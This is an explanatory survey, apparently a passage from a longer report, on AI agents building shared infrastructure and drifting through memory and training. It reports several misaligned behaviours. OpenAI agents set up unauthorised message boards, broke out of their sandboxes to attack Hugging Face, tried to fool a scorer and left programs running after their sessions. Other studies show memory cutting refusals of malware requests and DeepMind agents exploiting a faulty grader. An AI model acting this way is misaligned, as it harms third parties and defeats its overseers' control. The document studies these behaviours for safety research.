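- Can people undo the result? Correcting an agent's reward after it does harm is a workable safeguard only if people can also reverse the harm and remove what the agent has built.

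## Do agents build lasting knowledge and infrastructure unprompted?

On 12 May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent working elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note in shared storage that named the file and added "upload if found!" Nobody had told it to contact other agents, and its written reasoning suggests that it didn't expect an answer. Two months later, agents at OpenAI had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and organised an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

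The records of those two months are the most detailed evidence so far on whether agents build lasting knowledge or infrastructure unprompted. Most of this evidence comes from an OpenAI technical report and METR's investigation, both published on 26 August 2026.

### From one note to a message board

The shared storage was part of Artifactory, a service the agents could install software from. OpenAI had given them a shared login for it, which was all they needed to leave notes there. By the next day, other agents had found notes and started writing their own.

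According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unauthorised communication channels between agents often began when one agent saved a note or a file, usually as external memory. Another agent would find it, realise that other agents were present, and reply in the same place. A channel could therefore form without any agent having planned it.

By 4 July, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline the next day and started a new copy with tighter controls on 6 July. This also erased the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board, although another team at the company had seen an agent using it in late May.

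OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. METR traces it to an agent later known as PHASEONE10841, after its task from the ExploitGym benchmark. The agent had worked out that it could not retrieve the hidden string with the software flaw it had been given, and it posted one line asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. The founder apparently thought the others had all discovered messaging at the same moment, and did not realise that they had followed its lead.

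By METR's count, the roughly 1,200 agents on the board posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 7 and 13 July. The about 700 agents that joined the attack got out of their isolated test environments and into Hugging Face's systems by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details that people had left exposed online. Most were trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so they could fool it.

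OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the vast majority never used the board. Those that did usually took part in its projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

### What the agents built

The board started as a list of short messages. Over the next four days, the agents added ways to send long files, reach a particular agent, divide work and settle conflicts. They exchanged more than 5,000 files, which they split into pieces to fit the message length limit. Many agents had scripts for sending and reassembling the files.

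Mailboxes show how such a practice could spread. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder for messages addressed to it and announced this on the board, but no agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too crowded and created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. By 11 July it held 12 messages. Meanwhile, another agent had looked inside someone else's mailbox, reasoned that one of its own would be shorter than the main list, and set one up within minutes. The new mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

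The agents also adopted rules for things they shared. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal, and some files had an "owner", the only agent allowed to change them. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to use it because it was not the owner. It looked up how an earlier agent had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no agent vetoed the plan. The owner later returned, thanked the agent for taking over, and stopped writing to the file.

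A veto could also stop a plan. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The rules sometimes failed. An agent with a riskier proposal allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and they complained about both problems.

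On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who sent them. METR found 19 agents that had published keys for this purpose, and 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for notes. The founder sent it a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read that its "predecessor" had already inspected one piece of code, so it didn't inspect that code again. It then divided the search for a way to fool the scorer among hundreds of agents, some of which passed on parts of their assignments. While the new agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the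 board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the new agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

Some projects needed more than one agent. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent working alone could never see what the scorer did next. To get around this, agents near the end of their budgets left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents had stopped. Several early programs sent false alarms, but one eventually reported the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would probably not have got as far as the group did, even with much more time, though some of the steps may have been easier than they look.

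Most agents that did this work posted what they found with no clear benefit to their own task, though a few traded favours. METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Lasting infrastructure usually requires someone to put in work before others benefit, and here many agents were willing to do so.

### Memory that outlasted a run

The software container in which an agent worked occasionally reset, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left the board intact. In one transcript, METR found an agent puzzling over messages it did not remember sending. Agents seem to have started backing up their notes to the board because of these resets.

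A reset returns an agent to a known starting point only if nothing outside the container has changed, though developers often treat resets as if they always do this. An agent that was reset to its state six hours earlier and then read the board could recover most of what it had shared in those hours, along with everything other agents had posted in the meantime.

The agents also studied the resets, partly because they hoped to use one to restart their tasks under better conditions. When an agent asked on 9 July whether others had seen a reset, some agents blamed a shortage of computer memory. They dropped the idea after agents with plenty of memory reported resets too. Another agent thought the resets came at regular intervals and predicted the next wave, which did not come on time. After two large waves around the night of 10 July, several agents tried to build automatic monitors. One wrote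 a program that posted regular signals to the board, so that a break would show exactly when a reset had happened. METR's impression is that the program worked on 12 July and revealed a minor detail of how resets occurred.

The board also stayed in use after its organisers had stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. The eleven agents METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by then. Message signing began the next day, and a later set of agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice.

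On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Their model had different training, so the earlier agents' work reached them only through stored files.

Erasing the first board removed every message but did not change the models' weights. OpenAI says the agents that built the second board had trained while the first one existed. They had no notes to consult, but they may have kept the habit from training. This weakens the quick rebuilding as evidence that any capable agent would do the same.

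### How far the agents acted unprompted

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, and their instructions limited them to the intended flaw. In that sense, nobody prompted them to build anything, but several features of the tests and the main model made building much more likely.

Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw cannot be exploited in about 30% to 40% of its target programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Had agents discussed every task equally often, the figure would have been 22%. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

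(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that could do their task had little reason to look around, but those that could not might keep trying for days. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unusually persistent model. OpenAI had trained this internal research model to keep trying and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. These percentages don't show which model's agents were more likely to join, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind had the opportunity.

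Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI teaches its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and the training reinforced this. In one training run that fed into the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Some agents also got past a blocked task by probing the computers around them, and OpenAI rewarded them without noticing the probing.

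No one told the agents to build a message board, but they had learned from rewards that help might be available outside the task and was worth looking for. Their behavior was therefore not entirely unprompted, which makes it a poor test of Soares's view that capable agents will gather resources in pursuit of almost any goal. The behavior was concentrated among agents with unsolved tasks, which does fit his view, since they had the most to gain.

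It also fits the engineering reading, in which badly set tasks and permissive scaffolds are to blame. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions, with no change to the weights. But the tests measured only break-ins, and the first message board did not require a break-in, so agents in a stricter scaffold might still leave each other notes.

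### The easy answer they missed

The collective never reached its goal. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face had turned up little that helped.

The agents were also trying to get past a check that did not exist. Within hours of founding the board, they had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings, and any of them could have got full marks by handing in the right one. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym describes a further check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and the agents assumed that OpenAI had included it. OpenAI concludes that they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

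The agents' theories about resets were also often wrong, but they gave those up faster. Every new reset was evidence for or against a theory, and any agent could report one. They had no such evidence to test their belief about the scorer, because an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer and could not tell the others its score. Some agents left programs behind to try to find out the result, but METR found none that reported a pass or a fail.

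Sharing the mistake then made it harder to correct. The founder wrote in its notes that the scorer was strict, and its successor organised hundreds of agents on the board around that wrong belief for several days. In the river example, a single wrong note about snowfall data stopped later runs from trying something useful.

### What the investigators could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out METR's investigation over six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover the message boards used in training, the events of 19 July or OpenAI's own response, so the account of those comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from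 the report. METR states that nothing removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They could read what the agents had done, but could not repeat the experiment with a solvable task or a different prompt to see whether the agents would behave differently.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, METR could not rule out that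 it had deliberately misled the investigators, though they caught no case of this.

Some findings depend on these readings much more than others. Simple programs can count messages and test whether a signature is valid. To check that the transcripts were nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the point where an agent wrote each one. They found it for 93. The report quotes the messages that support its accounts of the mailboxes and the successor. It takes more interpretation to judge how much the successor directed and how much the agents gained from dividing up the work. The evidence that the agents built these things is therefore stronger than the evidence that these things worked well.

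### Other agents with somewhere to write

OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising message boards of several kinds since at least May, and METR notes reports that other companies' agents have made similar boards. The agents that turned an old German-language wiki into a message board in 2026 left about 18,000 posts there, under some 3,700 names they had chosen.

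That is about five posts per name, compared with more than fifty messages per agent on OpenAI's second board. The comparison is rough because an agent that loses its memory may return under a new name. METR could match names to agents at OpenAI because it had their transcripts. The wiki is good evidence that agents can settle on a shared place to write outside the conditions of Artifactory. But the number of posts doesn't show whether later agents used what earlier ones wrote, and knowledge accumulates only if they do.

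All these agents had somewhere to write, and those at OpenAI also had a task they sought help with. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested agents without a task. The prompt told each agent that it had "no external task" and could do what it wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles, and its last message in one cycle became its starting point for the next. It had a memory store that lasted across the cycles, and it could write to a human operator, who replied but did not normally start a conversation. It could not run code or act on anything else. The study tested six models from four companies, with three runs of each model.

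In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, set out to build "a rich knowledge base" and started with how ants find food. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have long used the same method in search algorithms. The agent proposed marking bad routes as well, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a simulation it couldn't run. In the last cycle, it found four bugs by going through the code step by step. Another agent built a system for managing its own knowledge.

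In four of the other eleven runs, the agents designed small experiments on their own behaviour, such as predicting what they would do first in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, they developed philosophical ideas about their own nature. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, while all three of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 did something different each time. Some models therefore seem more inclined to build than others, although three runs of each is too few to say by how much.

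Every model saved things to memory, from an average of about 6 entries per run for Grok 4 to about 32 for Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt weakens this as evidence of spontaneous building, because it told the agents that they maintained a database of memories and were made for "continuous exploration". Claude Opus 4.1, which saved the most, spent all its runs on philosophy. The agents also had no way to make a working tool or open a channel to other agents, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done so. It suggests that agents readily fill a memory store they are given, which is a much smaller step than creating one.

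### Byrnes's three steps, eighteen months later

In January 2025, Byrnes judged that public models lacked the full three-step loop. He was describing the models of that time, but evidence from 2026 shows how far his judgment still applies.

The agents on OpenAI's second board carried out all three steps for several days without a person taking part between steps. They came up with theories about resets and with ways of organising messages. They selected among these by dropping theories that new cases contradicted and copying practices that seemed to help. The surviving theories and practices stayed on the board for later agents. Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine also went through the three steps, but people had designed where those systems stored their results and the rules for what went in, whereas the agents at OpenAI set up both themselves.

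This loop depended on a group of agents sharing a board. Without it, each agent had only its weights and its own context, much as Byrnes described. The main model was also not public, so its behaviour does not directly contradict a claim about public models, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the board too.

The agents were weak at selection. They did fairly well when events kept testing their ideas, but badly when they had only their own judgement, as with the scorer. This pattern fits Byrnes's distinction between outside evidence and discernment well. The agents most lacked discernment, which he considers the most important ability in fields without a reliable check.

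Whether the loop could have continued is harder to judge. METR reports that many of the projects and conventions were still developing over the four days it studied. However, activity peaked on 11 July. Part of the growth before then came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so it doesn't show that the agents' discoveries were building on each other. The decline began when many runs ended at once, so the agents hadn't necessarily run out of ideas. Byrnes's judgement is out of date for groups of agents with a place to keep their work, but four days is too short to tell whether such a group can keep learning without a fixed end point.

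## Does accumulated experience change how agents behave?

Agents store what they learn so that they will act differently next time. Silver and Sutton are more hopeful than Soares that they will act better. Part of this disagreement can be tested by checking whether stored memories, tools and workflows can make an agent less safe when its weights stay the same. If they can, it also matters whether the agent has acquired a new aim or only lost a habit, such as refusing to write malware.

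An agent that has lost a habit should fail mostly in situations that resemble its recent work, and should improve when someone reminds it. If it has a new aim instead, it should pursue that aim in many situations and look for ways around whatever blocks it. Similarly, a notice above the sink may be enough to correct a nurse who has got out of the habit of washing her hands, but it wouldn't stop a nurse who wanted her patients to fall ill.

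### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents before and after a period of self-improvement, looking separately at changes to their weights, memory, tools and workflow. Several of the tests used RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. An answer counted as a refusal only if the agent clearly declined and wrote no code.

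Two of the experiments used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, and did not change its weights. In one, the agent kept records of its work on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises, and used them when it received a new request. It refused 46.3% of malicious requests (74) without this memory and 11.9% (19) with it. In the other, a search procedure spent 20 rounds revising the workflow around the model so that it would solve more programming exercises. Refusals fell from 36.3% (58 requests) to 5.6% (9).

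Shao and colleagues conclude that the workflow did more damage than the memory, but for refusals this is true only in relative terms. The new workflow removed 84% of refusals and the memory removed 74%, but the memory removed more in total, 55 against 49. The starting refusal rates also differ by ten points, although the model was the same and hadn't yet learned anything. Presumably the two scaffolds presented the requests differently, in which case the model's refusals depended on the surrounding text from the start.

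A model that refuses nearly everything at first can also start refusing less. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a larger model, refused 159 of the 160 requests. It then worked through three rounds of real software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. With those strategies in its context, it refused 87 of the 160.

### Why harmless work has this effect

The revised workflow can select harmful code, even though nothing about it looks dangerous. It asks the model for three separate answers, then uses another call to choose among them, which raised accuracy on ordinary exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%. But the call that chose the answer tended to pick more detailed ones. When the request was for malware, it chose a program that really contacted an attacker's server over a harmless one that only printed a message.

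Some simple arithmetic shows how far this alone could reduce refusals. Suppose each of the three attempts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final call picks a refusal only when it has nothing else to pick. The whole system then refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% in the experiment. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. Still, the calculation shows that an agent can become much less safe while its model refuses exactly as often as before. If the final call had picked a refusal whenever there was at least one, the same workflow would have refused 74% of the time (1 − 0.637³).

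The effect of memory is harder to explain, since notes about fixing software contain no advice to write viruses. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, and that safety training is shallow and added late, so other influences easily override it. A memory full of solved coding problems may also make a request for malware look like one more coding problem. Giving the agent equally long notes on gardening would help show how much of the drop comes from the notes' content and how much from the longer prompt.

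The researchers could examine causes more closely when the weights changed. They studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. They tested the models every ten steps over 200 training steps, and safety declined gradually. When they trained one model only to imitate its own correct solutions, it gave safe answers 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% after Absolute Zero. Training for performance therefore seems able to weaken refusals even when, as here, the problems and solutions contain nothing harmful.

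Another self-trained agent, which operated a computer through its screen, avoided phishing websites at first but later clicked on them. This change is harder to undo than one caused by bad notes, because deleting files won't restore the old behaviour.

### When the memory contains ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent's memory shows which actions earned high marks. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case listed past actions with customers' ratings or other feedback, followed by a new query. They gave the cases to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

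Without the histories, no model took an unsafe action, which here includes acting against the interests of the user or the business. With them, the models did so in 191 of 280 responses in one run of the experiment. GPT-5 gave the fewest unsafe responses, 14 out of 40, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most, 39 out of 40.

In one case, the history contained low patient ratings for advice to go to hospital. The next patient had been shot in the chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same kind of history, told the patient to call an ambulance and explained that the low ratings probably came from people who had not had an emergency.

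The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the results show what a misleading record can do, but not how often agents produce one themselves. A longer simulation comes closer to showing that. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady for the first 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. By round 60, its behaviour had collapsed. The timing means little because this was a single simulation, but it shows that an agent can be stable for a long time and then change because of one event.

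Shao and colleagues use the term "goal drift" for a similar case, in which an agent offered a refund to someone who had only asked about the exchange policy. But the agent's goal may not have changed. A new employee who read that refunds got top marks and explanations got poor ones might conclude that the company wanted refunds. Similarly, the agent may still have been trying to do its job, having learned the wrong lesson about what the job was.

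The differences between fields give some support to this milder reading. Most of the models failed less often in finance, where some queries involved obvious crimes, than in customer service. GPT-5 gave no unsafe responses in finance, but eight out of ten of its customer service responses were unsafe. A model that aimed to maximise ratings at any cost should have given unsafe responses in both fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this reading less well, because it followed the ratings almost everywhere.

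### Tools that carry their faults with them

In the tool experiments, agents first did a harmless job for which they might write a tool, then a similar job in which a careless tool could cause damage. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack compressed archives. The program works well on ordinary archives, but one containing a specially crafted file name could make it write outside the chosen folder and perhaps overwrite a system file.

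Across eight models and 25 such pairs of jobs, 65.5% of the second jobs were unsafe. The tool was at fault in slightly more than half of these cases. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. An agent that wrote a fresh tool each time might have made the same mistakes, so these figures are weaker evidence that experience changes behaviour. But reuse also allows a fault to sit unnoticed in a library until the agent meets a job where it matters.

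Memory also seemed to make agents slightly more likely to invent results. The researchers gave two models 30 tasks that required a tool, and broke the tool. Qwen3-Coder-480B made up a result in 22 cases with a memory of earlier successful plans and 19 without it, and GPT-4.1 did so in 21 and 18. A difference of three cases for each model could easily be chance.

### How much a reminder helps

If agents have lost a habit, a reminder should help. Shao and colleagues instructed agents with a memory to treat the memories as references and decide independently. In the revised workflow, they instructed the model that chose among the answers to avoid unsafe ones.

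| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from software work (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Revised workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Histories with ratings (average across models) | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

Each reminder reversed roughly a quarter of the change. On a sample of 50 software tasks, the agent solved 60% with or without the reminder about memory. The researchers also gave the self-trained models a short round of extra safety training on a thousand examples. This raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

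A warning worked much better when the danger was in someone else's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7% of the time by default and 69% of the time when the prompt told it to assess safety first. The model could already recognise many of the dangers but hadn't been checking for them, which is consistent with a missing habit.

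The weak effect of the other reminders doesn't prove that those agents had new aims. Each reminder was a single sentence set against a long record of what had worked, and people with bad habits don't always respond to notices either. If the weights are fixed, developers can correct the behavior more reliably by deleting the memory or restoring the old workflow. Doing so also discards whatever useful things the agent had learned, which gives developers a reason to put it off.

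### A hundred mathematicians and a faulty grader

Agents can also learn from each other's conduct. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had instructions that forbade cheating, according to Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI* (issue 472). They could post on a shared board and message each other privately. A shared library displayed every solution the automatic grader had accepted.

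The agents started at 11:18 and had correctly solved 37 problems by 12:15. Then one agent, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader that it could exploit by overriding mathematical notation, apparently so that a trivial proof would pass as the solution to a hard problem. The grader accepted the result and the library displayed it. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, including some that no one had solved before.

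It happened so fast that most of the agents never noticed. Of the 38 that did, 9 used the trick without much hesitation and 5 held back at first and then joined in. The other 24 refused and tried to stop it by warning other agents, filing bug reports and proposing repairs to the grader. One of them, prover-rho, called the conference a sham on the public board.

None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could report problems to the organisers, but nobody was watching the reports as they came in, and the agents could not dispute a solution or remove it from the library. The library showed everyone what the grader accepted. This was useful in the first hour, when agents that copied from it were building on proofs, but harmful after that, because they were building on tricks.

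The five agents that changed their minds are the most informative. They had the same weights and instructions as the 24 that held out. Some had watched dishonest proofs pass and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others had spent a long time on genuine proofs but lost the problem to an agent that used the trick, because a problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted a solution. They had learned from experience that honesty put them at a disadvantage and that cheating was safe. This change in their beliefs about consequences led to worse conduct without any obvious change in their goals.

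At least two of the five also reported the flaw and suggested how to fix it. An agent that had adopted cheating as its only aim would have had no reason to do this.

The result makes the Hugging Face incident, in which METR found no agent that alerted a human, look less typical. DeepMind's agents ran on a different model, were explicitly forbidden to cheat and had somewhere to send complaints, and any of these might explain the difference. One objector, prover-phi, also suspected that the exercise was a test of alignment. If some agents behaved well because they thought they were being evaluated, they might behave differently when they believed they weren't.

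### Learning what the grader wants

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have measured how much a model's behaviour depends on that belief. They studied reinforcement learning, which stores experience in the model's weights rather than in written notes. The two are connected, because developers often train models on records of what agents have done, and training affects how a model responds to the notes it later reads.

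A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to please its grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed. They further trained a saved copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and blog posts in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Then they gave both copies the same task and compared their behavior.

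Researchers tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but finishing its work then turned out to require the tool.

| What the model believed the grader rewarded | Early copy broke its promise | Late copy broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

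Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it) by about 2 for the early copy and about 68 for the late one. The late copy could keep its promise, and usually did when it thought the grader cared about that.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that have no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later copies increasingly sided with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The copies' choices changed much less when the grader wasn't involved in the conflict, so it is unlikely that the trend arose just because later copies were better at absorbing the documents.

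These copies of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model the public used. They also come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. In early December, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on another model, the open model Olmo 3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* compared copies from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result is hard to interpret, because it may mean either that the model isn't seeking reward or that the invented documents didn't work. The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning can produce this trait, but not that it usually does.

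If a model does have the trait, experience could change its behavior without changing its goal. A reward-seeking agent that learned from its notes that nobody checks for honesty might stop being honest, much as the five DeepMind agents started cheating after they saw the grader accept false proofs.

### Which traits training spreads

Whether a trait becomes common during training depends on how often it appears and how much it helps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this in a rule inspired by population genetics:

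Δθ = κη · π · Ā

For a given training recipe, the change in a behaviour after one batch of training is proportional to how common the behaviour already is, multiplied by its average advantage under the reward. So a habit that appears in half of a model's attempts and has an average advantage of 0.02 will grow twice as fast as one that appears in 1% of attempts and has an average advantage of 0.5. A related equation, fitted to a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

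Varied training probably prevents a model from learning narrow tricks, but *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a simple mathematical model, argues that it also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose training covers N kinds of task, each with its own trick, and that thinking about what the grader rewards helps equally with all of them. Each trick then earns reward in only 1/N of the training. If a trick starts out 100 times as common in its own kind of task as thinking about the grader is, the two will spread at the same rate when N is 100, and thinking about the grader will spread faster when N is larger.

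This argument concerns an idealised case, and whether it holds for large models has to be measured. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring it. The goal is to identify which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms.

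Good traits can spread as well. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved their behaviour on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main result on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The improvement carried over to fields left out of the training, as Millidge's argument would suggest, and the model was also less affected by prompts to adopt a bad character. The effect was much weaker on other models, possibly because the training data was not good enough for them or newer models had less room to improve.

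### Reconsidering an aim

Lost habits, misread records and attempts to please the grader can explain nearly all of these results. Soares's argument about reflection concerns a different kind of change, in which an agent asks what it is trying to do and arrives at a new answer. The nearest case is perhaps prover-beta, one of the objectors in DeepMind's swarm. It demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until they restored integrity. It put a principle ahead of its assigned work, which most people would approve of. But the organisers had given it both the work and the rule against cheating, so it was deciding which of their instructions mattered more.

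The other agents had little reason to go even that far. They worked on tasks people had chosen and received scores or ratings, and the swarm finished all 71 problems in under an hour and a half. A better test of Soares's view would let an agent choose its own goals for several weeks and record its reasons. Researchers could then show the record to a fresh copy with the same weights, after warning it that the reasoning might be wrong, since agents tend to trust their notes too much. If the copy rejected the new goals, the first agent had probably drifted into them. If the copy examined the reasons and agreed, reminding the first agent of its original instructions would be unlikely to change its mind.

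## Can behaviour be predicted from tests made beforehand?

A beginner who plays chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be almost certain that she will lose, but she can't predict exactly how. If she could predict each of the program's moves, she could play them herself and would be just as strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this limit on predicting a much better player after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who had found it impossible to write realistically about minds far beyond his own.

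The beginner's forecast works because she knows the program's goal and is predicting only who will win. Harm is harder to predict because people can't be sure what goal a trained system has, and the harm may come from how the system reaches it. In the river example, hardly anyone would have predicted the change to the reservoir's releases, even though anyone could have predicted that the forecasting errors would shrink.

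Vinge's point implies that a capable system will probably find some way to achieve its aim, which is a reason for pessimism if the aim is bad and for confidence if it is good. So the aim matters most, but tests reveal it only indirectly. They show how an agent acts in situations the testers thought of, and the testers have to infer the rest.

### A theorem about all programs

Some people argue that prediction is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, proves that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

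Suppose a checker could correctly tell, for every program, whether it would ever do something harmful. For any program T, we could build a new program that runs T in a sealed simulation and does something harmful if and only if T finishes. The checker's result for the new program would then reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every T, so the checker can't exist.

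The proof is sound, but like Moser and colleagues' result about self-improvement, it has little bearing on any particular AI system. It rules out a checker that is right about all programs, including ones built to defeat it. People can still prove things about programs designed to be checked, such as that a program that must stop after a million steps will finish.

Proofs of safety are likely to be hard to get, because nobody designs today's large models to be checkable in this way and nobody has a formal definition of harming people. An agent that writes and runs its own programs makes this harder, because someone would have to check those programs too. These difficulties come from how companies build AI now, and a different design could change them.

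### Three thousand clean runs

Without a proof, developers run an agent many times and count the failures. If it fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 runs, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 3,000 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below about 0.1%, because an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such 3,000-run tests. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 failures in 100,000 runs. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

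How much this matters depends on whether the danger lies in rare behaviour. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AI systems do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs, but thinks that misbehaviour on the tiny remainder could make an existential catastrophe more than 10% likely. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that systems with consistently bad aims account for most of the risk. A modest number of tests should reveal consistently bad aims, unless the system hides them, but even a very large number could miss rare misbehaviour.

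The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is looking for a way around this limit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to analyse what a model has learned and estimate from that how often it would fail catastrophically, without needing to see it fail. ARC conjectures that for any process with random inputs, some method of this kind can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling does.

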